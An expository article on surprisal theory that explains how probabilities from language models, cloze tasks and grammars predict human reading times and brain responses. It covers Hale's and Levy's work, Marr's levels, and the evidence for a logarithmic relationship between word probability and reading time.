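# Large language model surprisal as an explanation of human sentence processing

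## Surprisal, reading times and Marr's three levels

Surprisal measures how improbable a word is, given the words before it. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, use it in surprisal theory, according to which words with higher surprisal are harder for people to process. The linguist John Hale proposed the theory in 2001, and the cognitive scientist Roger Levy generalised it in 2008. Researchers can't observe the relevant probabilities in people's minds directly, so they estimate them, now mostly with large language models. These are neural networks that have learned, from very large amounts of text, to assign a probability to every possible next word.

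Surprisal estimates from language models predict reading times. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) pooled six sets of English reading data with more than 2.2 million measurements, and found that people spent longer on words that language models rated improbable. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) found that surprisal predicts reading times across five language families. GPT-2 small, one of the models in the English study, was trained on web pages without any data on how people read them, yet its probabilities help to predict how long someone will look at a word in a newspaper article.

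Language model surprisal may predict reading times well because comprehension consists largely of updating probabilities, and the model's probabilities happen to be close to a reader's. Or it may predict them well because it combines several things that slow readers down for unrelated reasons. What the prediction explains about comprehension depends partly on where the surprisal values and reading times come from, and partly on what kind of explanation one wants.

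### From probability to bits

Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, introduce the idea with the phrase "cream and sugar". A reader has seen *cream and*, and the next word turns out to be *sugar*. Its surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability in that position:

surprisal(*sugar*) = −log₂ p(*sugar* | *cream and*)

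The vertical bar means "given". With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If *sugar* has a probability of 1/2 after *cream and*, its surprisal is 1 bit. If *gravel* has a probability of 1/1024 in the same position, its surprisal is 10 bits, because 1024 is 2 to the tenth power. A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, however small the probability already is.

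This makes small differences between low probabilities matter a great deal. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono et al., 2026) points out that the gap between 0.01 and 0.99 should have the same effect on a reader as the gap between 0.0001 and 0.0099. Both are ratios of 99 to 1, or about 6.6 bits, although the first gap covers nearly the whole probability scale and the second covers less than 1% of it.

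The formula is not specific to language. In *What's Surprising About Surprisal*, Slaats and Martin (2025) note that one could also compute the surprisal of a red car after two black ones. They also distinguish surprisal from entropy, which is easily confused with it. Surprisal is calculated for the word that actually came, while entropy is the average surprisal of all the words that could have come, weighted by their probabilities, so it measures how uncertain the continuation was beforehand.

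To predict reading times from surprisal, the theory needs a linking hypothesis, a statement of how a theoretical quantity maps onto a measurement. In most versions the relationship is linear, so one more bit of surprisal adds the same number of milliseconds whether it takes a word from 1 bit to 2 or from 19 to 20.

### Where the probabilities come from

The oldest way to estimate a word's probability is the cloze task, in which participants see the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word. A word's cloze probability is the share of participants who gave it. In the norms that Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) analyse in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, the top completions of "He hated bees and feared encountering a" were *hive*, *swarm*, *bee* and *nest*. If 40 of 100 people had written *hive*, its cloze probability would be 0.4 and its surprisal about 1.3 bits.

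Cloze probabilities are attractive because they come from people, but they can't measure the very low probabilities that matter for surprisal. With 100 participants, the smallest value above zero is 1/100, and any word that nobody wrote gets a probability of zero and therefore infinite surprisal. Researchers avoid this by adding a small constant. Liu and Mei (2026), in *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading*, add 0.005, which limits surprisal to about 7.6 bits. By contrast, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, used a language model and obtained 25 bits, or roughly one chance in 33 million, for the most surprising word in their test sentences. Shain and colleagues estimate that matching a language model's precision by asking people would require millions of answers for each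 context. Some researchers also doubt that guessing the next word at leisure draws on the same processes as reading it.

An n-gram model estimates a word's probability from counts in a large body of text, so it needs no participants. To estimate the probability of *sugar* after *cream and*, it divides the number of times "cream and sugar" occurs by the number of times "cream and" occurs. If "cream and" occurs 1,000 times and *sugar* follows in 500 of them, the estimate is 1/2. The *n* is the length of the sequence. Short sequences leave out words further back in the sentence, while long sequences are so rare that most of their counts are zero. Trott and colleagues give the example of "feed my iguana". If the phrase never occurs in the text, its count is zero, and the model cannot use the many sentences about feeding a snake, because it stores strings of words without any information about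 which words are similar.

A probabilistic grammar instead represents sentence structure, using rules for building phrases that each have a probability. The probability of a syntactic tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it. To compute a word's surprisal, a program adds up the probabilities of all the trees compatible with the sentence before that word, repeats the sum with the word included, and takes the negative logarithm of the second total divided by the first. If a word rules out trees that hold three quarters of the total probability, one quarter remains, and the word's surprisal is 2 bits.

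Neural language models learn their own way of summarising the context. The network represents each item in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. It passes the embeddings of the preceding words through layers of adjustable weights to produce a probability for every item in the vocabulary. During training, a program repeatedly compares these probabilities with the word that actually followed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, so training on text about *snake* can also improve predictions involving *iguana*. A large language model is a neural language model with very many weights and a very large amount of training text. The size considered "large" has grown over time, from 124 million weights in GPT-2 small to 175 billion in GPT-3.

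These models use vocabularies of tokens, which may be words or pieces of words. When a word is split into pieces, researchers add the pieces' surprisals to get the surprisal of the word. This works because the pieces' probabilities multiply. If the first piece has a probability of 1/8 (3 bits), and the second has a probability of 1/2 given the first (1 bit), the word has a probability of 1/16 (4 bits).

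Language models are usually scored as predictors of text by their perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of their average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 16 means that the model does as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. On the stories that Liu and Mei used, GPT-2 small had a perplexity of 30.6 and the larger GPT-2 XL had one of 16.7, or about 4.9 and 4.1 bits per token. Perplexity is calculated from the text and the model's predictions, without any data from human readers.

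Buxó-Lugo and colleagues describe how the field moved from n-grams and grammars to large neural networks. This move made it harder to explain why a word gets the probability it does. A researcher who wonders why *sugar* got 1 bit can look up two counts in an n-gram model, or list the trees and rules in a grammar. A large language model also gives a probability, but nobody can yet say in general how much of it reflects grammar, word meaning, knowledge of coffee, or memory of a common phrase. The model is opaque, or a black box, in the sense that nobody knows the reasons for its output in terms that a theory of comprehension could use.

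### How researchers measure difficulty

In self-paced reading, the participant presses a button to reveal each word in turn, and the computer records the time between presses. The average was 332 milliseconds in one large dataset. The method is cheap and needs no special equipment. Unlike in ordinary reading, participants can't look ahead or back, and the method combines everything that happens at a word into a single number. In a variant called the Maze task, the participant chooses at each step between the true next word and a distractor.

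Eye-tracking gives a richer record. A reader's eyes rest on one spot, typically for 200 to 250 milliseconds, and then jump to another. Researchers call the rests fixations and the jumps saccades. Readers skip some words entirely, predictable words more often than others. Studies often use three measures. First-pass time runs from when the eyes first land on a word until they leave it in either direction. A regression is a jump back to an earlier word. Go-past time runs from the first landing until the eyes move beyond the word to the right, and includes any rereading in between. Suppose a reader looks at *sugar* for 250 milliseconds, jumps back to *cream* for 200, returns to *sugar* for 150 and then moves on. Ignoring the time spent on jumps, the first-pass time for *sugar* is 250 milliseconds and the go-past time is 600.

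Timkey and colleagues refine these measures by sorting trials by where the eyes moved next. Their "forward reading time" is first-pass time on trials where the reader then moved on to the right. Their "regressive go-past time" is go-past time on trials where the reader went back first. The reader of *sugar* above would count only towards the regressive measure. The split is based on existing models of eye movements, in which moving forward suggests that the reader fitted the word into the sentence without trouble, and a regression suggests that something went wrong.

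Difficulty with one word often slows reading of the next, an effect known as spillover. Researchers therefore also analyze reading times on the following word, or include the previous word's properties as predictors.

Electrodes on the scalp pick up two further signals, the N400 and the P600. The N400 is a negative swing in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. *Prediction in reading* (Wong, Reichle and Veldre, 2024) recounts how Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered it by having participants read sentences beginning "He spread the warm bread with". The N400 was larger when the last word was *socks* than when it was *butter*. Later work showed that sensible words also produce a larger N400 when their cloze probability is lower. The P600 is a positive swing at around 600 milliseconds. *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension*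 attributes the N400 to retrieving a word's meaning from memory and the P600 to integrating that meaning into an interpretation of the sentence.

Brouwer, Delogu and colleagues (2021), in *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension*, still considered it an open question which of the two signals corresponds to surprisal. There is good evidence that surprisal predicts the N400, though the relationship may not be linear. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* reports that surprisal raised to the power 0.6 accounted for the effects of both surprisal and raw probability in 27 of 30 combinations of language model and dataset. A linking hypothesis that suits reading times may therefore not suit brain responses. Most of these experiments also show one word at a time, at a fixed pace of 400 to 1,000 milliseconds per word, so participants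 cannot reread and have more time than usual to guess the next word.

### From surprisal to a measure of fit

Suppose a researcher now has a reading time and a surprisal for every word of a story. A simple correlation between them would prove little. Long words take longer to read, and so do rare words, and rare words also tend to have high surprisal. The researcher therefore compares two regressions, equations that predict one quantity from a weighted sum of others. The first contains only the controls:

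reading time = a + b × length + c × frequency + error

The second adds surprisal:

reading time = a + b × length + c × frequency + d × surprisal + error

*Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) sets out the usual procedure. The researcher estimates the weights on one part of the data and checks how probable each equation makes the reading times in another part. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood, and its average gain per word from adding surprisal is the language model's fit to reading times. A gain of 0.01 in natural logarithms means the measured times became about 1% more probable per word, on average. Gains of about this size are normal because reading times are very noisy. In Liu and Mei's self-paced reading data, length, frequency and the other controls together accounted for only about 8% of the variation. Published analyses usually add terms for the previous word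 and allow for differences in reading speed between people.

If adding surprisal to the regression improves its fit to new data, that is evidence that surprisal carries information about reading times that the controls lack. Researchers can also compare the fit when they replace one language model's surprisals with another's and keep the rest of the regression the same. This ranks language models by how well they predict reading times, just as perplexity ranks them by how well they predict text.

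But fit is averaged over many words, and most words in a novel or a news story are easy. Timkey and colleagues note that such texts contain few syntactically difficult sentences, so a good fit is little evidence that surprisal explains reading times on those. They therefore estimate the weight *d*, in milliseconds per bit, on ordinary sentences and apply it to difficult ones. For regressive go-past time, they take 12.4 milliseconds per bit as an optimistic figure. A word with 10 bits more surprisal in one sentence than in another should then take 124 milliseconds longer, which an experiment can test.

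### A sentence that misleads its readers

The test needs pairs of sentences that differ in difficulty and in as little else as possible. One of Timkey and colleagues' examples is "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion." Up to *dog*, the natural reading is that the hiker had been looking for a dog and found it. The word *was* rules this out, because *the dog* now has to be the subject of a new clause, and the hiker found out a fact about the dog. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence, meaning one whose beginning suggests a reading that a later word rules out.

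The control is "The hiker found that the dog was a delightful companion," in which *that* signals the new clause in advance. The critical word in both versions is *was*, with the same length and frequency and nearly the same surrounding words. Readers take longer on it in the version without *that*, and the extra time measures how much being misled slows them down.

One can describe this slowdown in terms of surprisal. *Was* is less probable after *The hiker found the dog* than after *The hiker found that the dog*, and the difference in surprisal, in bits, multiplied by the reading time added per bit, should give the delay. One can also say that readers have built the wrong structure and must repair it, which the control sentence doesn't require. Both descriptions predict a delay at *was*, but they differ over how long it should be and whether readers will look at the word slightly longer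 or look back to the start of the sentence.

### Marr's three levels

They may also be different kinds of explanation. The vision scientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding an information-processing system requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level describes what the system does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, splitting them into two piles should leave the total unchanged, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr observes that these four conditions define addition. The algorithmic level describes how the system does it, using a representation of the numbers and a procedure that works on them. A register might represent numbers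 as decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying as needed. The implementational level describes how the representation and procedure are physically realized. The register uses wires and transistors, but a child adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected. An explanation at one level is compatible with many different explanations at the others, and some phenomena need an explanation at only one or two levels. Discovering that the cash register stores its numbers in binary explains part of how it works, but not why shops add up prices.

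For reading, a computational-level theory would explain what people work out from a string of words and why that is the right thing to work out. An algorithmic-level theory would specify whether a reader who has read *The hiker found the dog* holds one analysis or several, in what form, and what processing steps follow when the reader reaches *was*. The implementational level concerns neurons, whose combined activity produces the N400 and P600 signals recorded at the scalp.

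Researchers usually place surprisal theory at Marr's computational level. Yoshida and colleagues treat it as a description of the goal of sentence processing that leaves representations and algorithms open, and *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) notes that its proponents presented it that way from the start. The fit is slightly odd because surprisal theory is about how long processing takes. A theory of addition specifies the total on a bill but not how long a cash register takes to print it, and two registers that compute the same sums can run at different speeds. Marr held that psychophysics, the measurement of how people respond to stimuli, bears most directly on the algorithmic level, because different algorithms fail in different ways under strain. Hale and Levy each gave reasons for linking processing difficulty to probability without specifying every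 step of the process, but Buxó-Lugo and colleagues dispute whether an opaque language model may supply the probabilities for a computational-level theory.

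## The case that surprisal explains processing difficulty

The strongest version of surprisal theory holds that grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world affect how long people take to read a word only by making it more or less probable. Two words with the same surprisal should therefore take the same effort to read, whatever made them improbable. The first argument for this view relied on a grammar, but its later defenders decided they didn't need one.

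### Hale's parser

In *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (2001), Hale assumed that people use the rules of their grammar directly when they read, with as little other machinery as possible. Linguists call this strong competence. Hale also assumed that a structure's frequency affects how people process it, and that readers are "eager", meaning that they draw every conclusion a word allows as soon as they reach it.

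Hale argued that, on these assumptions, the work of reading is ruling out analyses. Many trees fit the beginning of a sentence, and each new word eliminates some of them. Hale measured this work as the word's surprisal, which his parser, a program that analyses sentences, computes from the total probability of the trees before and after the word. The parser keeps every tree that still fits, so it never has to go back and build one it missed.

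One of Hale's test sentences was "The horse raced past the barn fell," which is about a horse that someone raced past the barn. Most English speakers take *raced* as the main verb, expect the sentence to end at *barn*, and get stuck at *fell*. Hale wrote a small grammar and estimated its main probabilities from 500 sentences of the *Wall Street Journal*, in which noun phrases with this kind of shortened relative clause were about seven times rarer than plain ones. *Fell* rules out every tree in which *raced* is the main verb, and its surprisal is 5.9 bits, while no earlier word exceeds 1 bit. Older theories explained the difficulty by supposing that readers commit to one tree and must reanalyse the sentence when it fails. In Hale's explanation, the right tree was available all along but had very little probability.

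Hale also looked at relative clauses, where people find "the man who you saw" harder than "the man who saw you". In a parsed collection of American English, Hale counted 4,768 relative clauses of the easier kind and 721, or 13%, of the harder kind. In a grammar with these proportions, *saw* in the easier phrase has a surprisal of 0.2 bits, while *you* in the harder one has 4.5 bits. Of those 4.5 bits, 2.9 come from the rarity of the clause type and 1.6 from *you* being one of three equally probable ways to begin its subject. The grammar correctly predicts which clause is harder, but it predicts the extra difficulty at *you*. Futrell, Gibson and Levy, in *Lossy-Context Surprisal* (2020), point out that people have more trouble at the verb of the harder clause, and that surprisal theory does not explain this.

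Hale's paper won a Test of Time Award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026, but most researchers no longer follow its first assumption. They take surprisals from neural networks, and *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* criticizes them for usually not arguing that readers have anything similar in their heads. Levy had given them a reason to think they didn't need to argue this.

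### From revised beliefs to surprisal

*Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007; in print 2008) defines comprehension as assigning a probability to every complete structure that a sentence could have. For example, "The girl saw the boy with a telescope" has at least two possible structures, depending on who has the telescope. A complete structure contains all the words of the sentence, including those that the reader hasn't reached yet. It also contains a syntactic tree, a meaning or anything else that one's theory of language requires, which Levy deliberately left open.

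Each new word changes these probabilities. Levy made one stipulation, which is that a word is difficult to the degree that the reader has to revise them. To measure the revision, he used relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence:

revision = Σ after(T) × log₂ [after(T) / before(T)]

Here *before(T)* and *after(T)* are the probabilities of a complete structure T before and after the new word, and Σ is the sum over all structures. If the word changes none of these probabilities, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the revision is 0.

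The garden-path sentence about the hiker shows what this amounts to. Suppose that someone has read "The hiker found the dog" and gives a probability of 0.9 to the structures in which the hiker found a dog, and 0.1 to those in which *the dog* begins a new clause. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The next word is *was*. It can't occur at this point if the hiker simply found a dog. If a new clause has begun, it has a probability of 0.2, and other words such as *had* and *might* share the rest. So:

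p(*was*) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

surprisal(*was*) = −log₂ 0.02 = 5.64 bits

To work out the revision, look at the structures that continue with *was*. Together they had a probability of 0.02. Say that those in which the sentence goes on to describe the dog ("was a delightful companion") had 0.015, and those in which the dog is doing something ("was barking") had 0.005. Once the reader has seen *was*, no other structures are left, so these two probabilities must add up to 1. They become 0.75 and 0.25. Both have grown by a factor of 50, and the revision is

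0.75 × log₂ 50 + 0.25 × log₂ 50 = log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits

This is exactly the surprisal of *was*. It would be the same if the 0.02 had been split differently, or among a million structures.

Levy's proof generalises this. Let P(T) be the probability of a structure before the sentence begins. For any structure that survives the word *was*,

before(T) = P(T) / P(*The hiker found the dog*)

after(T) = P(T) / P(*The hiker found the dog was*)

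Dividing the second line by the first cancels P(T) and leaves the probability of the shorter string over that of the longer one, which is 1 / p(*was* | *The hiker found the dog*). This ratio is the same for every surviving structure, so its logarithm can move outside the sum. The remaining *after* probabilities add up to 1, which leaves −log₂ p(*was*). The proof doesn't depend on what the structures are like.

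The 5.64 bits can be split into two parts. The probability of *was* is 0.1 × 0.2, and logarithms turn products into sums, so 3.32 bits come from the change of analysis and 2.32 bits from getting *was* rather than some other word that fits the new analysis. In the control sentence, "The hiker found that the dog was", the new clause is certain. If *was* again has a probability of 0.2 within it, its surprisal is only 2.32 bits. Surprisal theory attributes the first sentence's extra difficulty to this difference of 3.32 bits. At the 12.4 milliseconds per bit that Timkey and colleagues take as an optimistic figure, the difference would delay the reader by about 41 milliseconds.

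The division also shows that Levy's "revision" includes more than switching from one syntactic analysis to another, which accounts for 3.32 bits. The other 2.32 bits count because Levy's structures include the words themselves, so learning which word came next also changes the reader's beliefs. In an easy sentence, where the syntax is never in doubt, nearly all of a word's surprisal comes from learning which word came next.

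Levy thought the derivation answered an old objection to theories of prediction, that calculating what might come next seems a waste of effort. If readers keep track of the possible analyses of a sentence and update them, they will find improbable words harder without separately calculating or guessing what comes next.

Levy notes that the proof fails if something outside the sentence changes the reader's expectations just as the word arrives. The proof also assumes that readers keep track of every possible structure, which would take a great deal of memory. Levy replies that a few analyses usually have most of the probability, so a reader who kept only those would get nearly the same result. This reply is more reassuring for ordinary sentences than for garden-path sentences, in which a reader with limited memory would probably have dropped the correct analysis.

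A reviewer raised the more basic objection that a large change in a probability needn't take more work than a small one. A computer can replace 0.1 with 1 as quickly as with 0.11. Levy suggested that the brain represents probabilities as levels of activation, and that larger physical changes use more resources. This is a plausible guess about Marr's implementational level. The derivation shows how far a rational reader's beliefs should move at each word, but predicting processing times from that requires a further assumption about the brain.

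### The causal bottleneck

Levy called surprisal a "causal bottleneck" between what readers know about language and the difficulty they have with a word. He meant that this knowledge, however rich, affects difficulty only through the word's probability. Two theories of grammar that give every word the same probability in every context therefore predict the same difficulty, even if they differ in every other way.

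Levy illustrates this with a study by McDonald and Shillcock (2003), who found that a word's probability given only the previous word predicted eye movements in people reading British newspapers. They came close to concluding that readers keep statistics on pairs of words. That conclusion isn't necessary if surprisal is a causal bottleneck, because almost any knowledge of English will make a word's probability depend partly on the word before it. Frisson and colleagues (2005) found that the effect seemed to disappear when they closely matched the words' cloze probabilities.

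The bottleneck also means that arbitrary choices about how finely to divide up a grammar need not change the theory's predictions. A grammar could have a single rule for a verb followed by a noun phrase, or separate rules for noun phrases about living and non-living things. If both kinds are as common after verbs as elsewhere, the extra rules leave every word's surprisal unchanged. In a theory where readers slow down because rival analyses compete, the predictions would depend on whether the two kinds of noun phrase count as rivals.

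Surprisal theory gives the amount of work needed to update beliefs, whether those beliefs are about syntactic trees, meanings, a record of who and what the text has mentioned, or lists of numbers like those in a neural network. Futrell and colleagues call this property representation-agnosticism and consider it an advantage, since linguists disagree about which of these representations people use. For example, theories of syntax represent German word order in very different ways, but Levy could test predictions about German without choosing among them, because even simple rules captured which phrases tend to follow which. The grammars in Levy's paper have thousands of probabilities, but these come from collections of text, so the only number left to adjust to the reading data is the amount of difficulty per bit.

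In *Surprisal does not explain syntactic disambiguation difficulty* (2023), Huang, Arehalli and colleagues found much larger delays on difficult syntax than surprisal predicted, but they grant that the strong view is appealingly simple. People need prediction for many other things, so it makes sense to see how much of sentence processing it can explain before adding anything else.

Surprisal theory has explained some findings that other theories got wrong. In German subordinate clauses, the verb comes last. If readers have to connect the verb to each earlier phrase from memory, more phrases should make the verb harder to process. Surprisal theory predicts that more phrases make it easier, because each one gives the reader a better idea of which verb is coming and when. The experiments that Levy reviews, starting with Konieczny (2000), broadly agree with surprisal theory.

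Another case is ambiguity that the sentence never resolves. In "the nephew of the painter who shaved off his beard", either man may have shaved. In "the niece of the painter who shaved off his beard", only the painter can have. People read sentences of the ambiguous type faster, which is the opposite of what we would expect if rival analyses slowed readers down by competing. Surprisal theory explains this by the probability of *his*, which is higher in the first phrase because it sums the contributions of two analyses rather than one.

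If the causal bottleneck exists, psycholinguists can replace the grammar with any system that estimates readers' probabilities well. Levy wrote that "the cognitive entity of primary interest is the resulting probabilistic word model alone". He also thought any model then available was almost certainly too simple, because people were so much better at language than the best software. From this point of view, a large language model is a better estimator than Hale's grammar, and its inner workings don't matter.

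The explanation depends on the language model's probabilities being close to the reader's. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) calls this a key assumption that surprisal theory leaves unstated. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, give a reason to accept it. If the brain and a language model both predict text accurately, their probabilities should be similar, however each computes them. This argument has since weakened, because the largest language models predict text best but often fit reading times worse than smaller ones.

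GPT-2 would give a single surprisal for *was* in the hiker sentence, without dividing it into 3.32 bits for the change of analysis and 2.32 for the word. That total is enough to predict the reading time if every bit adds the same amount of time, but not if a bit of syntactic surprise adds more than a bit of any other kind.

Futrell and colleagues had to give up part of their agnosticism to account for memory. They consider a sentence in which Bob threw out some old trash, which is described at length. If *out* comes after the description rather than right after *threw*, the sentence is awkward and *out* is hard to process. Yet *out* becomes more predictable the longer the reader waits for it, so standard surprisal theory predicts that it will be easy. Futrell and colleagues therefore calculate surprisal from an imperfect memory of the context, in which *threw* may have faded. This requires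 assumptions about what memory keeps, but not about whether the memory is a tree or a list of numbers.

### Reading times on ordinary texts

The causal bottleneck makes a demanding prediction about rare words, which Smith and Levy explain with this pair of sentences:

- After the show, a performer who had really impressed the audience bowed.
- After the show, a performer bowed who had really impressed the audience.

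People read *who* and the words after it faster in the first sentence, where the relative clause directly follows its noun, than in the second, where the two are separated. The usual explanation is syntactic, since relative clauses are seldom separated from their nouns. But nobody writes *who* as the next word in a cloze task for either sentence, so its probability must be tiny in both. If syntax affects reading only through word probabilities, the difference between these two tiny probabilities has to produce a measurable delay, and in 2013 nobody knew whether it could.

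Smith and Levy analyzed two sets of reading times. In one, researchers had tracked the eyes of 10 people reading about 51,500 words of British newspaper text. In the other, 35 students at the University of California, San Diego, read short passages of American English in a self-paced task. After exclusions, the sets contained 166,522 and 51,552 measurements. Smith and Levy estimated each word's probability with an n-gram model that used the two preceding words, adjusted for words and phrases that had already occurred in the text. They then fitted a curve relating word probability to reading time, without assuming its shape in advance, while controlling for word length, word frequency and position in the text.

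Reading time rose linearly with surprisal, increasing by about the same amount each time a word's probability fell by a factor of ten, from nearly certain words down to words with a probability of one in a million. When Smith and Levy added a term that would let the line curve, its estimated value was close to zero in both datasets. Nine of the ten newspaper readers showed the pattern individually. The delay appeared on the word itself and the next one in eye-tracking, but only from the next word onwards in self-paced reading, though the total delay was nearly the same.

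The newspaper readers slowed by an estimated 3.75 milliseconds per bit of surprisal, so a one-in-a-million word, at about 20 bits, would add about 75 milliseconds to their reading time. Smith and Levy conclude that a word with a true probability of 1/100 is closer in reading time to a certain word than to a one-in-a-million word, although a typical cloze task would score the certain word at 100% and the other two at 0%.

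They also argue that the regularity of the result counts against a rival explanation, that predictable words are easy only because their meanings fit the context well. Fit and predictability often differ. For example, people rarely state the obvious, so an obvious remark is improbable but easy to understand. The rival explanation therefore has to account for why the difficulty of fitting a word into its context follows the logarithm of the word's probability so closely.

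Smith and Levy studied only English, but Wilcox and colleagues used eye-tracking data from eleven languages, with 29 to 54 native speakers of each. Seven of the languages were Indo-European, and the other four were Finnish, Hebrew, Korean and Turkish. Participants read 12 encyclopedia-style articles, which translators had kept the same in content across languages. Wilcox and colleagues computed surprisal with a multilingual language model and with smaller models they trained on one language each.

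With the multilingual model, surprisal improved the prediction of first-pass times in all eleven languages, by between 0.012 and 0.040 in log-likelihood per word. Each bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds in every language, close to Smith and Levy's figure. That consistency is impressive, given that Finnish has 15 grammatical cases and English hardly any, and that Korean and Turkish put the verb at the end. Curves predicted reading times no better than straight lines in any of the languages. This is weak evidence of a linear relationship in any single language, because the texts had only about 1,500 to 3,000 words and a slight bend would be hard to detect, but it is more persuasive across all eleven.

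They also found a small effect that the strongest version of the theory doesn't predict. When they combined the languages, adding entropy, the average surprisal of the words that could come next, slightly improved the predictions. Readers may therefore plan how long to look at a word before they know what it is, and such planning can't depend on the word's actual surprisal.

### The shape of the curve

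Researchers care whether reading time is linear in surprisal or in probability because each relationship suggests a different theory. On one view, readers build a sentence's meaning word by word, and prediction lets them do some of the work early. The time they save should be proportional to the word's probability. A drop in probability from 0.9 to 0.6 would then add about 30 times as much reading time as a drop from 0.01 to 0.0001, since readers do almost nothing in advance for either improbable word. On Levy's view, the first drop adds 0.6 bits of surprisal and the second adds 6.6, so the second should add about 11 times as much reading time.

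Smith and Levy offer another reason to expect the logarithmic shape. Suppose people process a word in small pieces, and each piece takes longer the less predictable it is. The word's probability is the product of the pieces' probabilities, while its processing time is the sum of their times. Logarithms turn products into sums, and Smith and Levy prove that the total time approaches a logarithmic function of the word's probability as the number of pieces grows, for a wide range of assumptions about the individual pieces. In the table's example, the delay for each piece is 1 minus its probability, in arbitrary units, and all the pieces of a word are equally probable.

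| Number of pieces | Delay for a word with probability 1/100 | Delay for a word with probability 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.69 | 6.02 |
| 100 | 4.50 | 8.80 |
| Logarithmic limit | 4.61 | 9.21 |

The two words take practically the same time when each is processed as one piece, but the rarer word takes almost twice as long when each is split into a hundred. This is the expected result if delay is proportional to surprisal, even though each piece still follows the linear rule.

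The strongest evidence for the linear view came from Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), who wrote sentences to control everything except predictability, which they measured with a cloze task. In their self-paced reading experiment, reading times were linear in cloze probability. Controlled sentences make it easier to be sure that predictability caused the differences in reading times. But cloze tasks can't distinguish among improbable words, where the two views disagree most.

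Shain and colleagues addressed the question using their 2.2 million measurements of people reading ordinary English, from six datasets that covered eye-tracking, self-paced reading and the Maze task. They took word probabilities from an n-gram model, a probabilistic grammar, GPT-2 small and two larger neural models, GPT-J and GPT-3. For each model, they fitted regressions in which reading time depended on the raw probability, on surprisal, or on surprisal raised to a power of 1/2, 3/4, 4/3 or 2, and tested them on held-out data. A power above 1 makes the curve steeper at the high end, so very surprising words add disproportionately more reading time. They also fitted a regression that could learn a curve of any shape.

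Shain and colleagues found that raw probability predicted reading times less well than every version of surprisal. Among the curves with a fixed shape, plain surprisal did best, and a regression that could learn any shape was no better. Reading times kept rising as a word's probability fell below about 2%, where a linear effect of probability would have left them almost unchanged. One dataset also had cloze probabilities for every word. These gave a similar result, but they predicted first-pass and go-past times less well than GPT-2 did.

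They also reanalyzed Brothers and Kuperberg's data. In *Are word predictability effects really linear?* (2024), they confirm that the effect is linear with cloze probabilities but find that it isn't with GPT-2's, which fit the self-paced reading times just as well. So the same reading times can support either theory, depending on where the probabilities come from. An eye-tracking study by Buggy and colleagues (2026) repeated Brothers and Kuperberg's experiment and found a logarithmic effect. FORRT's online record of replications lists this as a failure to replicate the original result in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*.

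The evidence from brain responses is less clear. Szewczyk and Federmeier (2022) found that the N400 depended on both probability and surprisal, as if readers prepared for likely words and also did extra work on unlikely ones. When Shain and colleagues looked for the same combination in reading times, probability made a significant difference beyond surprisal in only two of the six datasets. In the larger of these, people read more probable words more slowly, the opposite of the expected effect.

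Other researchers think that the curve is steeper than surprisal theory predicts. Some theories in which readers find an analysis by random sampling would explain why. Shain and colleagues found evidence for a steeper curve when they used GPT-J or GPT-3, but not when they used GPT-2. They trust the GPT-2 results more because GPT-2 fits reading times better, and they suspect that GPT-3's training data included the test passages, which would lower its surprisals for the rarest words and make the curve look too steep. Xu and colleagues (2023), who studied eye movements in several languages, also found that the shape depended heavily on the language model.

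On balance, the evidence from reading times best supports a logarithmic curve. This curve rules out the simplest version of the idea that readers save time by guessing. It doesn't establish that readers update beliefs about whole sentences, as Levy proposed, because the argument about small pieces and a theory by Norris (2006) both produce the same curve. In Norris's theory, readers collect blurry visual evidence about a word until they are sure what it is, and they need less evidence for a word they expected.

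Shain and colleagues acknowledge a finding that seems to favour an explanation like Norris's. Readers normally get a blurred view of the next word before they look at it directly. If an experimenter hides that word until they look at it, its predictability no longer affects first-pass reading time. Some researchers conclude that context has its early effects by helping people recognise words they can't yet see clearly.

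Shain and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion than Levy. They argue that probabilistic inference is an important source of difficulty, but explicitly do not commit to surprisal as the only way a reader's knowledge affects reading time. A linear relationship between surprisal and reading time across millions of ordinary words is compatible with other causes of difficulty, particularly ones that matter in only a few sentences.

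### Language models as model systems

When a language model's surprisals fail to predict reading times, a defender of surprisal theory can blame the language model. Wilcox describes this as a dilemma in *Going Beyond "Humanlike"* (2025). Language models greatly underestimate how much people slow down at grammatical errors, so either the theory needs an addition, or it is correct and people assign different probabilities than the language model does. Wilcox still thinks language models are useful for testing theories, because they turn a general claim about predictability into a prediction in milliseconds that can be wrong.

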